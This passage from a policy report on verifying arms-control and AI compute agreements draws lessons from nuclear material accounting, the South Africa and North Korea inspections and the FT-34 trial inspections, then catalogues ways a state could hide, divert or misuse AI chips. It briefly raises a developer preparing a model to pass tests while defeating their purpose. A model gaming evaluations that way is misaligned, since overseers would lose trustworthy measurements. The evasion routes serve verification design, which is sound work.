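| Produced, estimated from the reactor | 90 | 9 |
| In the declared store | 80 | 0.5 |
| Lost in waste | 2 | 1 |
| Unaccounted for | 8 | about 9 |

If the errors are independent, they combine to √(9² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 9 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly enough for a first bomb. In this example, inspectors couldn't tell whether 8 kilograms were in a secret vault or had never existed. Weighing the declared store more carefully would hardly help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the production estimate.

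The error is 9 kilograms because Fetter expected physical evidence to be accurate to about 10 percent. Complete and genuine operating records could reduce the error to several percent. The error in kilograms would also be smaller for a smaller programme. If a reactor had made only 9 kilograms, a 10 percent error would be less than a kilogram, so a missing bomb's worth would be noticeable.

The material balance is weak on its own, but it remains central to the IAEA's work. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) observed that the crises in Iraq, North Korea and Iran had drawn attention to secret plants, but that safeguards still depended on accounting for material at known ones.

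### What old reactors and uranium waste can reveal

Fetter's "nuclear archaeology" uses physical traces to check the records. A running reactor produces neutrons, and some of them turn ordinary atoms in its graphite or steel into radioactive ones that last for a century or much longer. The more neutrons the reactor has produced, the more of these atoms there are. Inspectors could take samples from several dozen points in the core, measure substances such as calcium-41 and nickel-59, and calculate how much plutonium the reactor could have made.

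If the reactor also made tritium, a form of hydrogen used to boost nuclear weapons, the calculation gives only a combined total. The same spare neutrons can produce either material, and the traces in the core look the same either way.

Inspectors can look for evidence of weapons-grade uranium production in the waste from enrichment plants. These plants increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and leave behind depleted uranium, known as tails. Natural uranium also contains a little uranium-234, which is even lighter. Making weapons-grade uranium removes slightly more uranium-234 from the tails than making reactor fuel does, so the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails is 10 to 12 percent higher. But the uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10 percent, so inspectors need to know where the ore came from.

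A cheater could also hide the tails. Fetter expected this to be hard if they came from a large share of a big country's production, but hiding the tails from a single bomb looks easier. By his figures, producing 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium leaves about a tonne of tails. Producing the IAEA's significant quantity, about 27 kilograms of such uranium, would leave about 5 tonnes, which would fit in one large American storage tank with a capacity of about 14 tonnes. The method is therefore better at detecting a large secret programme than a small reserve.

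A later article, *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology*, argues that these methods can also estimate past production without a declaration. But inspectors still need access to the reactor or the waste, and people who can explain what they find there.

### South Africa, 1991 to 1993

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA its first declaration that October. The declaration listed hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether the list was complete, because people had long suspected South Africa of building nuclear bombs.

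Most of the work concerned a pilot enrichment plant that had made highly enriched uranium between 1978 and 1989. South Africa first offered the plant's operating records. The inspectors wanted more, and also obtained the accounts, figures for electricity consumption since 1980 and the history of uranium imports. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many of its files went back to the mid-1970s.

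Former inspectors told PNNL that they reconstructed 15 years of operations with hand calculators. They also took samples of the records to the FBI and to forensic agencies in other countries, which independently confirmed the dates. One inspector said he never doubted the records, because he came to recognise the habits of the people who filled them in.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported apparent discrepancies in the uranium balance at both of the country's enrichment plants. It suggested that poor measurement might be the cause, since the managers had considered depleted uranium almost worthless and had never set up a formal programme to measure it. The report concluded that the inspectors had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

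The inspectors had also asked to visit Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert. They saw a corrugated metal building with a large concrete ramp on the floor, which their hosts said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took environmental samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing.

On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It had completed six bombs and made the uranium core for a seventh. Workers had melted down the last of the weapons uranium and returned it to the civilian atomic energy corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the IAEA's inspection agreement took effect. South Africa had also dug two deep shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for nuclear tests.

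South Africa's 1991 declaration seems to have included all the weapons uranium but omitted the weapons themselves. One of the inspectors later told PNNL that the agency would have had to raise the matter itself, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could have needed. That inference is reasonable, but it does not appear in the 1992 report.

After the announcement, the inspectors could ask much better questions. South Africa agreed to give them access "anytime, anyplace". They interviewed the main people in the programme and visited the workshops and vaults. They checked how much uranium had gone to the weapons makers and how much had come back, and even tried to sample thousands of waste drums on a hillside full of cobras to work out the uranium balance. They also compared the numbers on surviving bomb parts with the log books for each weapon.

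The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) says that the discrepancy at the pilot plant had shrunk substantially, and that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was now consistent with what the plant could have produced. The IAEA credited a second look at the operating records, including those from periods when the plant was shut down. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by the former IAEA official Olli Heinonen, says instead that the figures agreed once inspectors counted weapons uranium that South Africa had not reported before. But the IAEA found that this uranium was already under its inspection when the agreement took effect. The IAEA's explanation is more convincing because it comes from the people who did the accounting.

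Some gaps remained. South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it had used in experimental weapons, again because it considered the metal unimportant. The material balance for the second enrichment plant was still unresolved. Neither IAEA report gave the size of the discrepancies, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining uncertainty was smaller than the amount of material needed for a bomb.

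According to the Belfer Center, the IAEA's annual statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the countries where the agency saw no sign of undeclared nuclear material. Reaching that conclusion took 19 years, even though the government had given up its weapons and wanted to be believed. The delay was partly legal, because South Africa did not adopt the IAEA's stronger inspection rules until 2002.

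### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea sent the IAEA its first declaration on 4 May 1992. The country said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel just once, in 1990. The amount was only about 100 grams, according to *Presentations by David Albright*.

The IAEA's inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the liquid waste from the same plant. If both had come from a single batch of fuel, their compositions should have matched the declared history. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says that the results did not match that history and suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. Albright said the total might have been enough for one or two weapons.

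The samples were strong evidence that the declaration was wrong, but they could not show how much plutonium was missing. To work that out, the inspectors needed to examine more of the waste, which would show how much fuel North Korea had processed. American satellite images pointed to two likely storage sites that North Korea had not declared. The IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, said that one of them had been "covered and landscaped" the previous autumn, which was suspicious but did not prove what lay underneath.

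North Korea refused access, saying the sites were military. In February 1993 Blix demanded a special inspection, the IAEA's procedure for going beyond the places a country has declared. North Korea refused that as well.

In 1994 North Korea removed another source of evidence when it took the fuel rods out of its reactor in a way that made it impossible to tell from them how much plutonium it had already produced, according to NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)*. About a decade after the declaration, the IAEA reported that it still could not verify whether the declaration was correct and complete.

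South Africa's accounts also had discrepancies, so discrepancies alone can't distinguish an honest government from a cheating one. When inspectors asked questions, South Africa provided more records and allowed more visits, and the discrepancies shrank. North Korea refused to open a military site after its own samples had contradicted its declaration. An honest government might also refuse, to protect other secrets, but the contradiction makes an innocent explanation much less likely.

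### Syria's changing declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. Other countries helped remove and destroy them. But the OPCW kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly over the next decade. By late 2024 the OPCW had raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved seven.

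An amendment to a declaration can be an honest correction, since officials in a country at war may well lose track of old stocks. A cheater can also use amendments to admit only what inspectors have already found. Repeated amendments show that earlier versions were incomplete, but they give little idea of how much is still missing.

The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Syria had been under OPCW inspection for more than a decade when the undeclared munitions came to light in 2026, so it had either left them out of its first declaration or made them later.

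### How many AI chips are unaccounted for?

An AI agreement would face the same problem on its first day, because companies and governments already own millions of AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that if monitors could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only when a country joined.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would start with the owners' own reports. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. The two researchers think that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make the chips. The balance would be:

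unaccounted for = made − located − retired − destroyed

Chips are easier to count than plutonium in some ways. They come in whole units, and manufacturers outside the declaring country hold much of the evidence about how many exist. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could compare the number of finished chips with the number of parts that went into them.

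But a chip that has left a building leaves no traces comparable to those in a reactor core. Retired chips are a particular problem because an owner can store one in a warehouse and later switch it back on. Owners may also have kept poor records of chips they threw away, as South Africa did with its depleted uranium.

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten use them in their July 2026 paper.

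| Frontier AI chips | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide total | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, without a named owner | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other small or unknown owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| In facilities that Epoch AI has identified (overlaps with the rows above) | about 3 million | 15% |

Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources, so the other 85 percent are not necessarily hidden. Inspectors with access to company files would find far more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

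The limit is weaker than it sounds, because the figure of one million is a judgement about what further tracing would achieve, and nobody has done that tracing. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, so a government could secretly use chips that belong to a well-known company. A smuggled chip may still appear in the records under its first buyer. The total is also an estimate, and a 5 percent error in it would amount to another million chips. Manufacturers keep adding to the total, so any count soon goes out of date.

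Suppose inspectors accept the production total of 20.2 million chips, find 18.9 million and see records for 0.9 million that owners say they have retired or destroyed. That leaves 400,000 unaccounted for. If the production total could be wrong by 2 percent and the disposal records by 20 percent, the combined error is about 440,000. This is larger than the gap, so the missing chips might not exist, as with the 8 kilograms of plutonium.

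Inspectors could remove most of the production error by matching serial numbers from the manufacturers against the chips in each data centre. They would then have a list of specific missing chips to ask about, which is much more useful than an uncertain total. The disposal records would still leave an error of 180,000 chips unless inspectors could examine the scrap.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. One of its researchers gave a personal guess that chips with the computing capacity of 10,000 to 500,000 Nvidia H100s would escape such an agreement, and said that nobody knows the real number. Some would be chips that a country hid before the agreement began, and some might be gaming chips adapted for AI.

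If each chip in Epoch AI's total counted as one H100, the guess would run from about 0.05 to 2.5 percent of the total. Inspectors relying on accounting alone would have to know the whole balance to within one chip in 2,000 to rule out even the low end. Analysts can still use the range to test an agreement against hidden stocks of that size. He also expects the stock to shrink as chips wear out, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, but he knows of no good estimate of how long the chips would take to wear out.

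## What do trial inspections and exercises with simulated cheaters show?

Inspectors with limited access can miss most of the cheating in an exercise, but giving them enough access to catch it exposes secrets. In 1967 American officers tried to tell fake nuclear weapons from genuine ones. Officers who could examine only the outside spotted 3 percent of the fakes. Those who also had radiation instruments and X-ray images spotted 62 percent, but were exposed to 112 items of classified information.

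Exercises provide evidence of how likely inspectors are to notice a violation, which an analyst working on paper has to guess. Participants use real instruments and have limited time to decide what they are looking at. The organisers can count their mistakes, including accusations against an honest host, and record which secrets leak and where the two sides argue about access.

Some exercises test inspectors much harder than others. A practice inspection rehearses a procedure, such as counting the tanks at an army base. A technical trial checks whether an instrument or a method works. In a contest, one team plays the cheater and tries to defeat the inspection. Only a contest directly measures how well inspectors catch someone who is trying to fool them.

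### The CLOUD GAP programme

The United States began a programme of field tests called CLOUD GAP in 1962, after senior officials concluded that theoretical studies could not show what inspectors would achieve in practice. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Defense Department ran it together. *The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, an internal history of the agency's work up to January 1969, lists seven completed tests.

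The first practice inspection took place at Fort Hood, Texas, in 1963 and 1964. Teams of four counted armoured vehicles, and the organisers used the experience to write a manual of inspection procedures. In another practice inspection, observers used seven ground posts and 41 reconnaissance flights to track a large military movement that nobody tried to hide.

Later tests were harder. In 1964 and 1965, inspectors tried to monitor production at four American missile factories while their hosts tried to deceive them. Some inspectors had to stay at the perimeter, much like the Americans at Votkinsk two decades later. In 1967, other teams searched for signs of underground nuclear testing in Arizona and Nevada from the ground and the air, and sampled gas from the soil. The history describes how the agency designed these tests but gives no detection rates.

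Congress ended the Defense Department's participation in 1967, so the agency had to pay for the soldiers and equipment the department had supplied. The agency also began building a computer model, partly to avoid the cost of testing every set of conditions in the field.

### Genuine and fake nuclear weapons

The best-documented CLOUD GAP test is FT-34, a contest about dismantling nuclear weapons. The United States had offered to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000, with each country destroying weapons to supply the material. FT-34 tested whether inspectors could confirm that the weapons were genuine, and what they would learn by watching the dismantling.

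The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) reports the results of a trial inspection. Between June and October 1967, workers at four Atomic Energy Commission plants processed 40 genuine weapons and 32 fakes. The inspectors, almost all serving military officers, had four levels of access. The last column of the table gives the agency's estimate for a facility built to protect secrets.

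| Inspectors' access | Genuine weapons identified | Fakes identified | Classified items exposed | Items exposed in a special facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside of the weapon | 85% | 3% | 34 | 1 |
| Also a view through access doors, and a Geiger counter | 90% | 40% | 41 | 3 |
| Also neutron and gamma-ray instruments | 92% | 53% | 60 | 5 |
| Also X-ray images | 95% | 62% | 112 | 59 |

At the lowest level, the inspectors were right 48 percent of the time. Calling every weapon genuine would have been right 56 percent of the time, since 40 of the 72 weapons were genuine. The inspectors also made more false accusations than correct ones, with 1.5 false and about 0.25 correct in an average batch of 10 genuine weapons and 8 fakes.

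With X-rays, the same batch would produce, on average, about five correct accusations and half a false one. But almost half of the weapons in the test were fakes, far more than inspectors would expect in a real agreement. If only one weapon in 100 were fake, the same error rates would make about 89 percent of accusations false.

The detection rates also depend on which fakes the testers chose to build. The testers used four types, and expected inspectors to expose one more type at each level above the lowest, while the fourth type passed at every level. That would have given detection rates of 0, 25, 50 and 75 percent. A real cheater would use only the best fake, so the 62 percent average probably overstates the risk of being caught.

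Afterwards, specialists from the weapons laboratories judged the same weapons from the inspection data on paper. With the data from the radiation instruments, they spotted 23 percent of the fakes, compared with the officers' 53 percent. Seeing the weapons may have helped the officers. The officers may also have been more willing to guess, since they called 8 percent of the genuine weapons fake at that level, while the specialists called none fake.

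### Cheating in the laboratory

The inspectors also had to check the uranium and plutonium recovered from the weapons. They worked in the hosts' laboratories, where technicians secretly switched materials and altered equipment. The hosts cheated on 187 sample operations, and the inspectors caught seven, or about 4 percent. At least four of the seven detections came from faulty equipment or a technician's careless remark.

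The agency called this "a substantial risk for the evader" but also concluded that the inspectors could be easily evaded. The second judgement is better supported. By the deterrence formula, a 4 percent risk deters only a government that would lose about 25 times as much by getting caught as it would gain by cheating. Cheating on 20 samples would raise the risk to about 53 percent if each attempt were independent. But the attempts were not independent, because once the staff had repaired one faulty instrument, the same deception worked on later samples.

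Three experienced laboratory scientists then repeated the analysis and caught none of 12 evasions. Inspectors with a 4 percent chance of catching each evasion would miss all 12 more than half the time, so this result doesn't show that the cheating had improved.

In the test, the hosts made the uranium appear to contain about 2 percent more uranium-235 than it did. Specialists thought the overstatement could reach 5 percent before skilled inspectors would probably notice. On the 40,000 kilograms proposed for the Soviet Union, a 5 percent overstatement would hide a shortfall of about 1,900 kilograms. That is about 70 times the amount the IAEA associates with a first bomb, although it would have mattered much less to a country that already had a large arsenal.

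Weighing everything did not solve the problem. In one batch, the weights inspectors recorded for the weapons and for the resulting materials differed by 800 pounds (about 360 kilograms). The difference was 3 percent of the batch's weight, but it equalled about 93 percent of the fissile material recovered from a batch. The agency recommended weighing the fissile material separately and giving inspectors complete control of the laboratory.

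### What the plants revealed

The hosts did not try to hide classified information during FT-34, because the agency wanted to measure how much would leak. Some leaks came from objects that seemed harmless, such as empty shipping containers, which revealed the dimensions of weapon parts. One inspection team learned a secret by analysing a tiny sample from a supposedly clean work area.

According to the estimates, a special facility with standardised tools, covered weapon surfaces and thorough cleaning would cut the leaks at the lowest level from 34 items to one. But the inspectors would still be very poor at spotting fakes. With X-ray images, 59 items would leak even there.

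The number of items is only a rough measure of the damage, so the agency asked experts to score the information's value to a foreign country. They gave 27 points to the information added by the radiation instruments, 97 to that added by X-rays and 445 to that added by watching the complete disassembly. The laboratory specialists, working on paper, correctly identified every weapon only when they had complete access.

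The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a staff memorandum written soon after the field work, judged the test's value doubtful. The staff said the test had confirmed what they already expected. They also noted that the government had decided it didn't matter whether the destroyed weapons were genuine, as long as the agreed amount of nuclear material went to peaceful uses.

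This is a good objection to spending so much effort on identifying fakes, but it makes checking the material more important, and the inspectors had failed at that. The test also gave planners measured error rates and specific leaks to fix. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency drew the opposite lesson to the one the Commission's staff drew. It recommended another full rehearsal before any foreign inspectors came, because FT-34 had shown that planners could not anticipate every problem.

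No agreement on dismantling warheads followed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, the tests led American officials to see verified dismantlement as difficult and perhaps impossible without revealing secrets.

Britain and the United States returned to the problem between 2000 and 2015. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) describes managed access exercises and joint measurements, including a 2011 exercise in which an American monitor inspected with an optical instrument. Such work can improve procedures for shielding secrets. But the two countries are close allies that already share nuclear weapons information, so their exercises are a weak test of how much an adversary would learn or tolerate.

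More recently, researchers took radiation measurements in bunkers at a former Swiss military base, in an experiment organised with a UN research institute. In the scenario, inspectors had already picked out the suspicious containers, so the measurements tested what inspectors can learn about a container from instruments, but not whether they would have found the right one.

### First Look

In the summer of 1968, Britain and the United States tested inspection over a much larger area, about 2,000 square miles of southern England. Their exercise, First Look, assumed an agreement limiting land and air forces. Lord Chalfont, a Foreign Office minister, had announced the exercise the year before as "Cloud Gap 15", according to Hansard (1967), the record of the British Parliament.

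Earlier CLOUD GAP tests had mostly examined one inspection method at a time. First Look compared whole systems, which each inspected the area independently. The methods included visits to bases, observation from outside, aerial reconnaissance and unmanned sensors. *Eagle eyes look for illegal arms* (Horeb, 1968) describes two-man crews, each with an American observer and a British driver, tracking 30,000 British troops on summer exercises.

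Seven weeks into the exercise, an official involved in it told Horeb that a small number of people could check an agreement without much obtrusive equipment. This was encouraging but weak evidence, because the exercise had six weeks left and the official gave no error rates. Neither Horeb nor the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history mentions a simulated violation, so their accounts show only that inspectors could observe forces that may not have been trying to hide.

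First Look was also a demonstration for other governments. Representatives of 12 NATO countries visited, and the organisers invited members of the Geneva disarmament conference. Of the conference's five Eastern bloc members, only Czechoslovakia had formally accepted by early August. In October the minister Fred Mulley told Parliament that it was too soon to draw conclusions (Hansard, 1968). When an MP asked him the following month to publish the findings, Mulley promised to make them widely known but had not decided how (Hansard, 1968).

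### Rehearsing chemical inspections

Governments also rehearsed chemical inspections while they were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. In national trial inspections, a country tried out draft rules at one of its own chemical plants. Britain also held practice challenge inspections at military sites and drew on them to develop managed access, which later became part of the treaty.

These rehearsals could show which rooms and documents an honest host would want to protect, and how long an inspection would take. They were a weaker test of catching cheaters, because the inspectors and hosts often worked for the same government. The practice visits for the biological weapons protocol had a similar weakness. No government has ever requested a real challenge inspection under the chemical treaty, so all experience with them still comes from exercises.

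### Searching for a nuclear test that never happened

Scientists began testing the seismic network for a comprehensive nuclear test ban long before governments agreed on a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts, which included specialists from both sides of the Cold War, first met in Geneva in 1976. It held international trials of seismic data exchange in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995, the year before the treaty opened for signature.

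The experts could practise on real earthquakes, but the trials mainly tested whether countries could collect, share and analyse the data, not whether a cheater could hide an explosion. Over two decades, the group developed ideas that became part of the treaty's verification system. Daley cites this as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement. He also notes that the group worked within established arms control institutions, which don't exist for AI.

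The CTBTO, the test-ban treaty's organisation in Vienna, rehearsed on-site inspection in a large exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008 and a much larger one in Jordan in 2014. IPS's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014) quotes a description of the 2008 exercise as "only a test drive around the block".

In a 2014 exercise in Jordan, inspectors searched 1,000 square kilometres beside the Dead Sea for the site of an imaginary nuclear explosion, in a scenario involving two invented countries. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) reports that the search lasted five weeks and used 150 tons of equipment. The inspectors tried 15 of the 17 methods that the treaty allows, some for the first time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14) in Jordan*.

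More than 200 people took part in the CTBTO's field exercise, some of them playing officials of the inspected country. Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* puts the cost at about $10.3 million, including equipment and services donated by governments. An exercise on this scale can reveal problems that a written scenario would miss, such as equipment arriving late or officials refusing access to a building.

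Some traces of an explosion soon fade, and CTBTO's *Testing the CTBT Final Verification Measure* (2023) calls the deployment of inspectors extremely time-critical. The organisers in Jordan had spent four years preparing, whereas inspectors would have little warning of a real violation. The organisers also compressed the 130 days the treaty allows for an inspection into five weeks, according to *LANL Team Joins Jordan Field Exercise to Evaluate CTBT Development Progress* (Dillon and Tabirian, 2015). The shorter schedule put the inspectors under pressure but gave a hostile host less time to wear them down with disputes.

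In CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014), the organization's head, Lassina Zerbo, said the exercise had shown that it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us". That claim goes much too far. The exercise could show that a large team was able to deploy and use its instruments together. But a secret tester would first try to avoid setting off an alarm, and the exercise began after an imaginary alarm had already led to an inspection of a defined area.

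The simulated explosion was also fairly large, with a yield of 0.5 to 2 kilotons, according to *Radionuclide observables during the Integrated Field Exercise of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The National Research Council thought a careful cheater testing in hard rock should not exceed 0.5 kilotons. Even if inspectors found the simulated explosion, that would not show they could find the smaller test such a cheater would choose.

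The study compared two ways of looking for 17 radioactive substances. Laboratory measurements of soil samples were more sensitive than measurements taken directly on the ground. Results like this can help inspectors decide which samples to take and where to analyse them. After receiving the inspectors' report, the treaty's Executive Council decides whether a country has broken the treaty.

### Early trials for AI

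Trials of AI verification have started with software that lets organisations check one another's claims without exchanging data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed how parties could inspect code together, then run it on private data from more than one organisation. Each party would see the result but not the others' data.

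One technology for doing this is confidential computing, which uses special chip features to protect data while the chip processes it. Recent Nvidia AI chips support it. Harack argues that the demonstrated approach could be used at scale today for commercial AI, but he doubts that current versions could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

The demonstration was a technical trial among willing partners. Harack reports no detection rates and no team that tried to cheat. The trial therefore supports the claim that cooperating organisations can run an agreed check privately, but it provides little evidence about whether the check would catch a government that supplied false data or tampered with its chips. The check also could not reveal a data centre the government had never declared.

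FT-34's laboratory tests are a warning here, because inspectors used sound methods on equipment that the host had secretly altered. Where state secrets are involved, Harack proposes a data centre that both sides oversee. The developer's computers would create a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint, when they did the original work. The centre could later use it to check whether the developer had supplied the same data for inspection. This would reduce the host's control over the final check, but the check would still depend on the original computers producing accurate fingerprints.

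Harack also wants to keep parts of the tests secret from the developer, who might otherwise prepare a model to pass them while defeating their purpose. The FT-34 organisers faced a similar problem and trained the inspectors separately from the staff who knew which weapons were fake.

Researchers have also begun to measure how much information AI checks disclose, and Daley mentions work that measured and reduced it in six narrowly defined verification tasks. This is closer to FT-34's count of exposed secrets than to a general promise of privacy. But Daley cautions that it does not show a whole monitoring system could protect secrets from a hostile state. He wants AI trials to run in short cycles so that the tests can keep up with the technology.

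## By what routes could a state break an AI agreement unnoticed?

A state could break an AI agreement by using chips it never declared, diverting new chips from the factory, or secretly misusing declared chips. It could also spread the work over many small sites, develop methods that need less computation, work in a country outside the agreement, steal a finished model, or focus on research that needs few chips. Most proposed monitoring tracks large collections of chips, so it is weakest against routes that need only a few.

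### The agreement and its threshold

Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China ban any undeclared training run above a compute threshold. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside an AI model, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting text or some other task. The finished model is a large file of weights. A large run uses thousands of AI chips, which are processors that do enormous amounts of arithmetic at once, for weeks or months. Developers measure a run's size by the number of operations, or single steps of arithmetic, that the chips perform.

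Proposals for the threshold vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which give figures. Those four would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations (10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Three of them also set a lower threshold, between 10²² and 10²⁵, above which training would need a licence or monitoring.

The strictest proposal is the draft treaty in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² operations and forbid those above 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have forbidden it.

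A cheater has to work out how many chips these figures require. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. The table gives the rounded results.

| Threshold (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in a month | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 10 | 1 |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 80 |
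| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 800 |
| 10²⁷ | 1 million | 80,000 |

A low threshold is therefore much easier to break in secret, but the cheater also gains less by breaking it. A state that secretly reached 10²⁴ operations would have used a quarter of the computation behind DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. Before calling such a run a serious violation, an analyst would have to say what the state could do with the result. The Senate Intelligence Committee similarly wanted the Joint Chiefs to say how many hidden missiles would matter.

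### The catalogue

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three parts: finding existing chips, tracking new ones and preventing the misuse of monitored ones. The first three rows of the table follow their scheme, and the others cover routes it leaves out or mentions only briefly.

| Route | What the cheater needs | What others might see | Main countermeasures | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
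| Chips never declared | An existing stock, a building, power and cooling | Purchase records, heat, power use, staff who talk | Chip accounts, satellites, challenge inspections | Better for large sites than for small ones |
| New chips diverted from production | Help inside the supply chain, or a secret factory | Missing serial numbers, odd shipments or payments | Tracking each chip from factory to data centre | Promising, because few factories exist, but untried on this scale |
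| Declared chips misused | Control of a declared data centre, and false records | Power use or data traffic that doesn't fit the records | Inspectors, cameras, repeating samples of the declared work | Most technical methods unfinished |
| Many small sites training together | Chips at several sites, with links and software to join them | Traffic between sites, chips missing from the accounts | Tracking chips as well as buildings | Companies have done it openly |
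| The same capability with less computation | Better methods, or an existing model to build on | Perhaps nothing until the model is in use | Lower thresholds, limits on research | Strong evidence that requirements fall quickly |
| Territory outside the agreement | A willing or inattentive host | Chip exports, payments, travelling staff | Export controls, monitoring of rented chips, wider membership | Depends mainly on politics |
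| A stolen model | A way into the developer's network, or an insider | Signs of a break-in | Keeping weights in a few guarded places | Protection against the most capable states may take years |
| Research that needs few chips | Skilled researchers and a small computer cluster | Recruitment, researchers who stop publishing, informants | Limits on research, interviews, whistleblower programmes | Early evidence that many advances needed little computation |
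| Disguised facilities, decoys and falsified sensor data | Control of the site or the instruments | Disagreement between independent sources | Several different kinds of monitoring | Little public research |

### Hidden, diverted and misused chips

A state could hide undeclared chips in a secret standalone cluster or inside a known data centre (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). A known data centre already has power, cooling and a reason to exist, so satellite images may show nothing new. Inspectors could count the chips inside, but many data centres have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, and some of that work is secret government business.

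Diverting new chips looks harder, because so few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, and that tracking chips from existing factories would be enough. But they assume each government's tracking works and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's. China has its own growing chip industry, so the suspected cheater might also own the factory, as the Soviet Union did at Votkinsk.

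The draft treaty is stricter about chip-making machines than about chips. A chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a state could join, build up a chip industry, leave, and keep making chips for many more. Members could normally sell one another chips, but selling the machines would need unanimous approval from the treaty's Executive Council. If tracking proved impossible, the draft would ban all production of AI chips, which would also end their harmless uses.

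A state that misuses declared chips can leave a training run out of its records or describe it as something else, such as inference (running a finished model to answer questions). It can also declare the run truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule.

Baker and colleagues would use compute accounting to look for unrecorded runs, comparing the work a data centre declares with the work its chips could have done. This has the same weakness as the plutonium balance, because a small error in a large total can hide something important. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and the accounts are accurate to 1 percent. The error equals the work of 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in a month. Those chips would need nearly 80 years to reach 10²⁷, so the same accounts could work very well for a threshold of 10²⁷ operations but be useless for one of 10²⁴.

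Another option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. With current methods, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only run one, so slow links could let a data centre run models for customers but not train them. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to read any code. However, training methods that need less communication would make slow links a weaker barrier.

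The technical checks are generally not ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of development. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around checks that rely on chips or attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared chips because inspectors can always fall back on having the power cut and checking that it stays off. That would work against secret misuse. A state could still expel the inspectors and switch everything back on, but then everyone would know. The draft treaty allows this risk of a quick, open breakout so that people can keep using existing AI.

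### Many small sites

A state could use distributed training to split a large training run across several sites, whose chips each do part of the work and regularly exchange results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each doing the work of one with 100,000. They argue that even if this cost 30 percent more, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it.

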